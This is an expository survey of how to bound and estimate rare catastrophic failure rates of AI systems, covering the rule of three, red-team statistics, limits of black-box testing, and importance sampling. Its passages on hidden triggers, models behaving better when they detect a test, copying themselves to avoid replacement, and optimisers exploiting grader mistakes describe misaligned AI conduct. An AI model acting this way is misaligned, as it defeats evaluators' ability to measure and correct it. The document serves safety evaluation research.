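(1 − ε)^n ≈ e^(−εn)

If each independent test draw has probability ε of being catastrophic, the chance that all n draws are clean is about e^(-εn). This chance is below 5% when ε is above 3/n, so a clean test gives 95% confidence that ε is at most 3/n. A bound of 10^-6 therefore requires about three million clean draws. If the test finds one catastrophe, the same bound requires about 4.7 million draws.

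Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule of three to surgeons. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a given complication can rule out only rates above 3%.

After a clean test, the probability that ε is below the bound depends partly on what we had reason to believe before the test, so a confidence of 95% does not mean that this probability is 95%. Suppose that 95% of systems fail 0.3% of the time and the rest never fail. A system that sometimes fails has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 trials. Because such systems are so common, a system that passes still has a 48% chance of being one of them.

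### An old limit in software

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight-control software whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10^-9. Software that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10^10 hours. Running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take an average of 114 years.

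Engineers usually fix bugs as they find them, so Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs so rarely cause failures.

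Redundancy looks more promising, but it helps less when the components fail together. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million executions, and their failures are independent, a majority vote fails only about three times in 10^12. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. The models in a reward-model ensemble also tend to fail together.

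Testing cannot easily establish independence either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. That is 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, yet a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, expressed the limit in terms of future performance. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer began with no opinion about its failure rate, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

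t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 clean hours has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants an even chance of a million clean hours, must have believed almost from the start that the system was that reliable.

Other branches of engineering can justify such beliefs more easily. A bridge that holds twice its expected load will probably hold the expected load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no comparable measure of stress, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than too much of any one thing. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

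These results do not set a fixed limit on what tests can establish. In a short retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that they did not propose such a limit, although they are commonly read as having done so. They note that cheap computing has made much longer tests possible, so the main doubt is now often whether the test equipment works and recognises every failure.

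Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing could show that a program meets the aircraft standard if it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. An AI that proposes a few plans a year is more like this program than like a flight computer. Its developers could sample millions of plans for every one carried out.

### How much a clean result should change our minds

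*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. The paper is a July 2026 preprint from a security company's research laboratory. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the earlier odds between the two hypotheses by this ratio gives the new odds.

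Let the riskier hypothesis be a failure rate of p₁ and the safer one a rate of p₀. The likelihood ratio of n clean prompts is

[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, is 0.77 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would now put the chance of the higher one at 44%. The result does little to separate the two rates because it is unsurprising under either.

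The next table uses Kaur's calculations for 520 prompts. In each row, the safer hypothesis is that the true rate is half the one shown. A multiplier below 1 favours the safer hypothesis.

| Higher failure rate | Clean test multiplies its odds by | One failure multiplies its odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

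For rates above about 0.13%, a clean test is stronger evidence than a test with a single failure. Kaur uses this to answer critics who consider safety benchmarks almost worthless. The answer is right for common failures, since a clean run of 520 prompts is strong evidence against a rate of 1%. But the comparison with a single failure is less impressive than it sounds, because we would expect about five failures at a rate of 1%, so seeing only one also favours the safer hypothesis. The two results favour opposite hypotheses, with the clean result stronger, only for rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

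For rare failures, Kaur calculates what a test can certify if testers can afford at most 10^5 trials. The standard is that a clean test must at least halve the odds of a rate p compared with a rate of p/2. This requires

p ≥ ln 2 / (0.5 × 10^5) ≈ 1.4×10^-5

No clean test within that budget meets the standard for rarer failures. Comparing the system with one that fails half as often is demanding, but even if the alternative never fails, the threshold only falls to 0.7×10^-5.

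Certification below the threshold is possible with enough trials, although Kaur describes it as impossible. Three million trials would allow certification down to 4.6×10^-7 by the same standard. Current test suites are much smaller, and the largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing a dangerous system 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. The regulator should then want the test to cut the odds of danger by a factor of 100. Kaur finds that this takes 915 clean prompts when the dangerous rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. For a rate of 10^-6, the same formula gives about 9.2 million.

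### Tests that need few trials

These numbers are large because random prompts rarely reveal the difference between a safe system and a dangerous one. Suppose instead that a skilled team can get harmful output from 90% of dangerous systems but only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. One failed attempt is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%. Two independent failed attempts cut the odds of danger by a factor of 81.

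A high success rate against dangerous systems isn't enough to make a failed attack strong evidence of safety. If the team succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 85% of safe ones, five failed attempts provide less evidence than one did in the earlier example. Kaur therefore criticises reporting only how often attacks succeed.

Suppose engineers want to know whether the billion plans include 1,000 catastrophic ones that L scores above all the others, or none at all. Checking 1,000 random plans will almost certainly find nothing either way. But if the engineers draw three million random plans, rank them by L and check only the winner, they will find a catastrophe 95% of the time when the catastrophic plans exist. A safe winner therefore cuts the odds that they exist by a factor of 20. This test works because L ranks the catastrophic plans highest, so it gives no such assurance about hazards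 that rank lower.

To measure how well a test distinguishes dangerous systems from safe ones, testers need a reference system that they know is dangerous. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such systems but seldom publish how often their tests catch them. Testers also need to know how often the test flags a safe system, which is harder to measure. A reference system may also be easier to catch than a real dangerous system, especially if the real one behaves better when it detects a test.

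Testers must also count a hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, as a single trial. Repeating that trial means starting again with a different expert or fresh randomness.

### Harm that tests rarely trigger

In the preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (February 2026), Srivastava asks how badly a tester can misjudge risk when harmful behaviour appears only on certain trigger inputs. Here ε is the share of test inputs that are triggers, and δ is their share in actual use, which may be much larger. For example, developers might test a self-driving car on trips that rarely involve snow, then sell it to someone in a snowy region.

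A passive tester draws m inputs at random from the test distribution. If every trigger input causes harm and no other input does, Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the risk in use has an average error, for at least one possible system, of at least

(δ/4) × (1 − ε)^m

To see why, suppose a second system differs from a safe one only on triggers. With probability (1 − ε)^m, the test contains no trigger, the two systems give identical results, and the tester must give the same estimate for both. The true risks are 0 and δ, so that estimate is off by at least δ/2 for one of the systems. This argument gives a bound twice as large as the published one. If the trigger is snow, which occurs on one test trip in 10,000 but on half of the owner's trips, a tester who observes 1,000 trips can be wrong by 23 percentage points on average.

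An adaptive tester chooses each input after seeing the earlier results. Srivastava's proof places the triggers at random, so that every new input has the same probability ε of being one, however cleverly the tester chooses. The resulting lower bound is

(ε/4) × (1 − mε)

This result is much weaker because it is only of order ε. When ε is 10^-6, it shows that a tester may be wrong by at least a quarter of a millionth, but always guessing zero without testing would be wrong by only about a millionth on average. Srivastava concedes that this construction cannot make triggers rare in tests and common in use, because randomly placed triggers are on average equally rare in both. The theorem therefore doesn't show that adaptive testers will miss large risks.

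The needle argument fills part of this gap when the tester doesn't know what inputs the system will receive. Suppose the possible inputs fall into a billion groups, only one of which causes harm, and the system will receive inputs only from that group. If the harmful group is equally likely to be any of the billion, a million queries have at most a 0.1% chance of reaching it, whatever the tester's strategy. But if the tester can query L and the harmful cases are among those L scores highest, the tester may be able to use the scores to find them, as in the test of the top-ranked plan.

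Under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, Srivastava also argues that a system could hide harmful behaviour from every black-box tester with realistic computing power.

White-box tests could in principle avoid these difficulties by recognising the harmful state inside the network. Srivastava shows that, with a perfect detector of that state, about a million samples are enough to estimate the risk to within one percentage point with 95% reliability. For an accuracy of 10^-6, the theorem's sufficient number rises to about 10^14. Better methods might need far fewer, but this theorem does not make white-box testing practical for very rare risks.

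The hidden triggers in these proofs are worst cases, and Srivastava acknowledges that ordinary trained models need not contain any. But tests can miss an optimiser's failures even without a hidden trigger, because options that are rare in tests become common in use when the optimiser selects them.

### Selection after the test

In the billion-plan example, 100,000 random plans will probably all be safe, and engineers who check them will correctly conclude that ε is at most 3×10^-5. Yet an optimiser that keeps the highest-scoring of three million plans returns a catastrophic one 95% of the time. That bound is still true, but it applies to plans drawn at random, not to plans selected for their high scores.

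One remedy is to test the system with selection switched on. If 3,000 runs of best-of-1,000 all return safe plans, the rule of three limits the risk per run to 0.1%. These runs use three million draws, but the engineers have to inspect only the 3,000 winners. If they instead checked all three million base draws and found them all safe, the bound on ε would be 10^-6. Best-of-1,000 can multiply that by at most 1,000, so the limit on the risk per run would still be 0.1%.

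Checking the base draws also gives a bound that holds for any L, so the engineers can retrain the reward model without repeating the test. If they test only the winners, the old result no longer applies after retraining, because the new L may rank different plans first.

The test of winners is still useful after a modest increase in search. Best-of-10,000 is the same as running best-of-1,000 ten times and keeping the highest-scoring winner. If each run has a risk of at most 0.1%, the larger search has a risk of at most 1%. But after another hundredfold increase, to a million draws, the upper limit on the risk reaches 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

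### A tested base rate with bounded selection

The result of a base test carries over whenever engineers limit how much more likely selection can make any option. Suppose they check three million independent draws from the base distribution and find no catastrophe. With 95% confidence, ε is at most 10^-6. They then use a quantiliser with q = 1%, which can make H at most 100 times as likely, so

risk per use ≤ ε/q ≤ 10^-6 / 0.01 = 10^-4

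This argument needs no formula for U and no limit on steepness. It also works for best-of-100, but not for a limit on KL divergence, which restricts only an average.

The 95% confidence applies to the test, and raising it to 99.9% takes only about 2.3 times as many draws. The 3 in the rule of three becomes 6.9, so 6.9 million clean draws are enough.

The figure of 10^-4 is a cautious limit, not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later calculations can backfire, and recommends using all the available information and the full range of plausible rates. For example, if every value of ε was equally plausible before the test, its expected value after three million clean draws is about 3.3×10^-7, and the quantiliser's expected risk is at most 3.3×10^-5.

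*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several cautious limits makes the problem worse. Suppose engineers check the three million draws for ten kinds of catastrophe and find none. Adding the ten separate limits of 10^-6 gives a limit of 10^-5 on the total probability, but the rule of three gives a limit of 10^-6, because no draw contained a catastrophe of any kind.

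### What the bound assumes

The draws must be independent. Testers often produce many prompts from one template, or sample several answers to the same prompt, and these tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur describes a standard correction for groups of size g whose results have correlation ρ, which divides the number of trials by

1 + (g − 1)ρ

If the three million draws are 25 answers to each of 120,000 prompts, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, they count as about 880,000 independent draws, so the limit on the quantiliser's risk rises from 10^-4 to 3.4×10^-4. Kaur cautions that this correction is approximate.

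Someone or something must also recognise a catastrophe in each draw. A person who spent one minute on each of three million plans would need about 25 working years, so engineers would rely mainly on an automatic detector. If the detector catches half of all catastrophic plans, whatever their type, the limits on ε and on the risk double. If it always misses one type, such as plans whose harm appears only years later, a clean test puts no limit on how common that type is. L may also give these plans high scores, especially if people with the same blind spots trained both L and the detector.

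Engineers with a good detector could check each chosen plan before anyone carries it out, instead of testing the base distribution. This takes fewer checks unless the system runs millions of times. Testing the base distribution is more useful when the system must act too quickly for a check, or when recognising the harm takes an investigation too long to repeat before every use.

Finally, the base distribution must be the same in use as it was in the test. Further training or new prompts can change it. If users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, the risk averaged over users is still at most ε/q, even if a few prompts are much more dangerous. But an attacker who keeps sending the most dangerous prompt can raise the risk far above that average.

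Test prompts often differ from real ones. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real users and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is weak evidence about attacks, because ordinary queries may look nothing like an attacker's.

The difference may be larger when a model acts as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) compare asking a model whether it would copy itself to avoid being replaced with putting it in that situation as an agent. A questionnaire describes the situation in a few sentences. An agent would have to work out the same facts from many emails, chat messages and files, and it could act on them directly. They call their evidence preliminary, but the point about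 the base distribution does not depend on it, because three million clean answers to questionnaires are not draws from the distribution of an agent's actions.

### The cost of a lower risk

To limit the risk per use to r with 95% confidence, engineers need about 3/(q × r) clean draws. The table shows how quickly this number grows.

| Acceptable risk per use | Clean draws with q = 10% | Clean draws with q = 1% | Clean draws with q = 0.1% |
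|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 10^-4 | 300,000 | 3 million | 30 million |
| 10^-6 | 30 million | 300 million | 3 billion |
| 10^-9 | 3×10^10 | 3×10^11 | 3×10^12 |

Cutting q from 1% to 0.1% gives the engineers better plans, but they need ten times as many clean draws to keep the same guarantee. They would need the same increase if they kept q at 1% and demanded a risk ten times lower.

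A risk of 10^-4 may be acceptable for a single decision, but it adds up over many, as Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows. An observer who began with no opinion about ε and has seen three million clean base draws should assign an even chance to the next three million all being clean. If the quantiliser makes catastrophes 100 times as likely, the same observer should assign an even chance to its next 30,000 uses all being clean.

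A system that makes a million decisions with a total acceptable risk of 0.1% needs a risk of at most 10^-9 per decision. With q = 1%, showing this with clean tests requires 3×10^11 draws. At 1,000 draws a second, this would take nearly ten years, and a detector would have to judge every draw. Engineers who need such low rates have to estimate them indirectly, for example by importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often than they naturally occur and then corrects for this.

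## Estimating risks too rare to sample

In importance sampling, engineers draw options from a proposal distribution, which they design to contain many failures, and correct for this by weighting each failure they find. If the base distribution gives an option x probability p(x) and the proposal gives it g(x), the estimate from n draws is

ε ≈ (1/n) × sum of p(x)/g(x) over the catastrophic draws

A catastrophic option that the proposal makes 500 times as likely therefore counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is unbiased (it equals ε on average) as long as the proposal gives some probability to every catastrophic option that the base distribution can produce.

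Take the 10^9 plans again, 1,000 of them catastrophic. Suppose that a million plans disable a safety sensor and that these include all the catastrophic ones. Engineers who suspect this make half their draws from the sensor-disabling plans and half from the whole domain. Each sensor-disabling plan becomes about 500 times as likely, so its weight is about 0.002. In 100,000 draws, the engineers find about 50 catastrophic plans, and their estimate is

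50 × 0.002 / 100,000 = 10^-6

The count typically varies by about 7 between runs, so the estimate has a standard error of 14%. Plain sampling would need 50 million draws to match that precision.

### The region the sampler misses

If there are also 9,000 catastrophic plans unrelated to the sensor, ε rises to 10^-5. Only the 50,000 draws from the whole domain can reach these plans, and there is a 64% chance that they miss all 9,000. In that case the engineers again find about 50 catastrophic plans and report a rate of 10^-6, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7×10^-6 to 1.3×10^-6. The true rate is ten times as high, but the engineers cannot tell this from their data. A quantiliser with q = 1% could then have a risk of 10^-3 while the engineers believe it is at most about 10^-4.

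The estimate is still unbiased, because occasional overestimates balance the frequent underestimates. If the draws include one of the 9,000 plans, that plan's weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 2.1×10^-5. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that cannot be negative has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true value. No such limit applies to underestimates. A high estimate is therefore good evidence of danger, but a low one may only reflect the engineers' choice of where to concentrate the sampling.

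To rule out a second hazardous region, the engineers would have to search for it, and the bump argument applies to that search too. Checking only the top-ranked plan from each search by L, as in the earlier tests, can help if L ranks the hazards highest. In the original example, 100,000 runs of best-of-1,000 return about 100 catastrophic plans, each with a weight of about 1/1,000, which again gives an estimate of 10^-6. Sampling this way rarely reaches hazards that L ranks low, but selecting plans by the same L would rarely return them either.

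### Rare tokens in small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), poses this as a research problem for language models. The task is to estimate how often a model's highest-scoring next token is a chosen target token, given a precise description of the input distribution. The target is an ordinary token that stands in for a catastrophe.

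The experiments used three small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions. The true probabilities came from running 2^32 random inputs, about 4.3 billion. The methods were then tested on tokens with true probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and were limited to far fewer runs of the model.

Two importance-sampling methods search for inputs that produce the target token. One uses gradients to find which tokens at each position raise the target's score, and samples those tokens more often. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, favouring those with a higher target score.

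Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a failure without needing to find an input that causes it. It records the network's internal activity (its activations) or its final token scores on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution lies where the target token would score highest. The simplest version fits a normal curve to the target's score minus the highest score of any other token. If this difference averages −6 with a standard deviation of 1, the estimated probability that the target scores highest is about 10^-9, even if it came nowhere near doing so on any sampled input. The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A logistic curve, which is also bell-shaped, gives 1.9×10^-5 for the same mean and standard deviation, nearly 20,000 times as much.

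A more elaborate version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded activation into the part that favours the target token and the rest. It then combines each first part with every second part, so 1,000 inputs yield a million synthetic activations. This is valid if the two parts are independent. Before splitting the activations, QLD rescales them to remove correlations, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

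Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and that both beat plain sampling. However, their main accuracy measure becomes infinite when an estimate is zero, so before comparing the methods they adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Engineers estimating an unknown risk would have no true probabilities to fit the formula to.

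### Training against the estimate

In adversarial training, developers search for an input on which a model fails, train the model to handle it, and repeat. Once they stop finding failures, they have nothing left to train on, even if failures remain. Wu and Hilton propose training the model to reduce an estimate of its failure probability instead, and they show that this method generalises adversarial training.

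Importance sampling estimates the risk by adding up only the failures that the search found, each multiplied by its weight. Training to reduce this estimate therefore means correcting those failures, which is a weighted form of adversarial training. Activation extrapolation can return a positive estimate even when the search finds no failures, so training can continue. This is an improvement over adversarial training if the extrapolation is accurate.

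But the estimate then becomes an objective, and training may lower it without lowering the true probability. Suppose the target token is catastrophic and always wins on a special group of inputs that makes up one in ten million. Training that moves the average lead on ordinary inputs from −6 to −8 reduces the normal-curve estimate from 10^-9 to 6×10^-16. The true probability stays at 10^-7 because the target token still always wins on the special group. Importance sampling has the same problem if training removes every failure in the region the sampler reaches but leaves failures elsewhere.

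### Reaching a failure in stages

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same small models and true probabilities to test another approach, adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if a tenth of activations pass the first of nine rising thresholds, and a tenth of those that pass each threshold also pass the next, the probability of passing the last is 10^-9.

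The method starts with activations drawn from a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs, and scores each by the target token's lead. At every stage, it discards the activations that score below the current threshold, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random while keeping them above the threshold. These moves use gradients of the fitted distribution to keep the activations realistic. Multiplying together the fraction of activations kept at each stage gives the estimate.

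They also replaced the accuracy measure with one that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates. With this measure, the methods can be compared without first adjusting their outputs. The importance-sampling methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because their search found no input that produced them. QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, while multilevel splitting was less biased but had more scattered errors.

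When underestimates and overestimates were penalised about equally, multilevel splitting beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. QLD had the lower loss when underestimates were penalised much more. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate risk, but overestimating on this benchmark doesn't guarantee that its estimate for another system will be an upper limit on that system's risk.

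Measuring such small probabilities is difficult even on a benchmark. At a probability of 10^-9, the token appears only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate treated as the true value has a standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu found that this noise was too small to explain the differences between the methods.

Their estimates depend on the fitted distribution. They chose one with heavier tails than a normal curve because normal versions typically had about five times the loss during tuning, but they still traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. The sampler may also reach activations that no actual text could produce. They therefore describe the results as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits on risk. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, unlike real prompts, and nobody has shown that the method works as well on large models.

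### Calculating without samples

For some networks, engineers can estimate tail probabilities without running the network on any input. For example, if an output is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it exceeds 5 with a probability of 2.9×10^-7. A formula gives this immediately, whereas sampling would take about 3.5 million draws on average to produce one such output.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to multilayer perceptrons, simple networks of fully connected layers, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The method describes the activations in each layer by their cumulants, which are the means, the covariances and further measures of how far the distribution departs from a normal one. It uses the network's actual weights to calculate how each layer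 changes the cumulants, until it reaches the output.

The main theorem covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions (the functions that units apply to their inputs). For sufficiently small target errors, the method matches sampling's accuracy with less computation, and the saving is a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers and 256 units per layer, the method outperformed sampling across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the event became rarer.

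The method benefits from random weights because the activations of a wide random network are close to normal. Training can create exceptions that barely change the first few cumulants. Suppose an output follows a standard normal distribution except for a one-in-a-million chance of being exactly 10. This changes the mean by only 10^-5 and the variance by about 10^-4, but raises the chance of exceeding 9 from about 10^-19 to 10^-6. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on estimates calculated this way could greatly reduce catastrophic risks. They have so far demonstrated this training only in simple cases, such as teaching one network to imitate a random network of a different width.

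The approach also needs a mathematical description of the inputs and of what counts as a loss. Wu and colleagues give board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as examples. A description of everything people might ask a chatbot is much harder to write.

### Sampling from a less safe version

Many language models refuse a dangerous request almost every time but comply occasionally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, at least one answer was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

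To estimate these rates with fewer samples, they built an unsafe version of each model to serve as the proposal. They used activation steering, which meant adding the average difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples to its activations as it wrote. This made harmful answers more common. They then weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it than the unsafe version was.

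The weights become unstable if the two models differ too much. If steering makes each of an answer's 100 tokens 10% more likely, the answer becomes nearly 14,000 times as likely, so small differences between answers can produce very large differences in weight. Angell and colleagues kept the models close by mixing the original model's predictions into the steered model's, and by letting the original model finish each answer after a set number of tokens. They used a subset of the requests to choose how strongly to steer, how much to mix and when to switch to the original model.

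Mixing also meets the condition for an unbiased estimate, because any answer the original model could write remains possible, though its probability can be tiny. With an equal mixture at every token, a 100-token answer that the steered model would never write may have only 2^-100, or about 10^-30, of its original probability. Switching back to the original model earlier reduces this loss. Meeting the condition still doesn't ensure that a sample of realistic size will contain every kind of failure.

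The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method could estimate a probability around 10^-4 from only 500 samples. But Angell and colleagues left out requests for which all 10,000 ordinary answers were harmless, about 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, because they had no positive rate to compare. The comparison therefore supports the method for rates that extensive sampling can detect, but provides little evidence about its accuracy at 10^-6 or below.

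They also asked another model to reword the requests without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most dangerous of 25 rewordings raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from 9.3×10^-7 to 19%. An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to the risk from a close paraphrase, so engineers need to sample prompts as well as answers.

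Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* estimates a model's compliance rate by extrapolating from less safe versions of it. The experiment blends the token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version whose ability to refuse has been largely disabled. As the original model's share of the blend increases, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line. For example, if compliance is 10% when the original model's share is 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, extending the line gives an estimate of 0.001% for the original model.

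The test started with 200 harmful requests and kept only those that Qwen never complied with in 100 attempts. The task was to identify which of these Qwen would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer attempts, and did better than importance sampling. The test measures how well a method ranks prompts, so estimates that were all ten times too low would have scored just as well. The importance sampling also drew directly from the disabled model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found useful. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an observation that may not hold elsewhere.

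### From a test set to deployment

A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to people who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts the risk at the larger scale by measuring each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a random answer to the query shows the harmful behaviour. This probability can be 10^-6 or 10^-3 even if every answer the testers have read was harmless.

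The method relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose Q is 10^-6 at n = 100 and 10^-4 at n = 1,000. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts the same proportional fall with every further tenfold increase in n. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

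The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, against 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while the simpler method's were too low 72% of the time.

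If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude and the average error was 1.7 orders, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. But the average absolute difference between forecast and true probability was below 0.02. Most of these experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which takes little compute but does not count other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

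Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors*, a summary for general readers, presents the method as a way to anticipate failures that a small test would miss. The method can do this when the riskiest test queries are milder versions of the queries that will cause failures later. It can go wrong if one query in a million contains a phrase that always produces harm, while queries without the phrase follow the formula. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of missing the phrase. If it does, the forecast in the example above for the riskiest of a million queries would be 6.5%. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of those million queries contains the phrase and has an elicitation probability of 100%.

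Extreme-value theory doesn't prevent this, because its results describe the limit of very large samples and don't specify how large a sample must be. Jones and colleagues recognise that a test set may be too small to show how the tail behaves. They also assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries, but attackers may adapt to the model.

### How failures shade into ordinary behaviour

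All these methods can estimate failure rates below the limit that the rule of three sets for samples with no failures, but each relies on an assumption about how failures relate to behaviour common enough to observe.

| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The proposal produces every important kind of failure often enough to appear in the sample |
| Activation extrapolation | A curve fitted to ordinary activity remains accurate where failures occur |
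| Multilevel splitting | The fitted distribution is accurate in its tails, and a series of increasingly failure-like states leads to every important failure |
| Cumulant calculation | A few summary numbers for each layer determine the tail of the output |
| Blending with a less safe model | The logarithm of the failure rate keeps falling in a straight line up to the original model |
| Extreme-value forecasting | The riskiest queries in use lie on the same curve as the riskiest queries in the test |

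Refusals suit these methods fairly well. A model's tendency to refuse varies by degree, and researchers know how to shift it gradually, so they can learn about a rare harmful answer from related behaviour that is more common. The methods are much less suited to a model that behaves safely unless its input contains one particular 12-digit code. If 11 correct digits have no more effect than none, neither the model's outputs nor its failure rate on other inputs gives any warning. A white-box method might detect partial matches inside the network, but only if the network computes them.

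Engineers can test the assumptions on failures that are rare but still measurable, as Jones and colleagues did by checking forecasts against 90,000 queries. Success makes a modest extrapolation more credible, especially if the method also works on several unrelated kinds of failure. It cannot confirm a forecast for a billion queries, because a hazard that first appears at one in ten million would not have affected any of the earlier checks. It also does not show how to build a proposal or a less safe model for a kind of harm nobody has identified yet.

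## Do optimisers reach such regions in practice?

Even an accurate estimate of ε applies only to options that nobody has selected by score. Whether an optimiser ends up in H also depends on how it searches. Some researchers expect capable AI systems to have no reason to look for the options their graders misjudge. Others expect gradient training to miss those options because they are too narrow a target. The experiments partly support both views, but they also show optimisers finding errors that ordinary training had left in place.

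### Agents that do not chase a grade

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard* that nobody needs a learned objective that is safe to maximise, because developers need not build an agent whose only aim is a high score from a grader. Turner accepts that such an agent would look for the grader's mistakes, and is 95% confident that any real grader makes some, because the number of possible plans is exponentially large.

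One premise is Turner's view that a reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws. This reward is useful even though nobody wants a dog that lifts its paws as often as possible. A reward can therefore be good for training even if maximising it would be terrible.

Another premise is that an agent that wants diamonds, rather than high scores for diamonds, has a reason to avoid fooling itself. It can predict that a plan designed to trick its own judgement would produce few diamonds, so it doesn't search for such plans. Turner imagines a mother with two possible sons. One wants to work hard at school, and the other wants to carry out whatever plan his mother would rate most highly. As the boys get cleverer, the son who wants high ratings discovers that she overrates any plan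 that involves spending time near a gym teacher she likes, a discovery that is no use to the son who wants to work hard.

If both premises hold, L has to be accurate only for situations that arise in training. Turner adds that the scores may stop mattering late in training, because a superintelligent system could set its own learning rate (the size of each training update) to zero.

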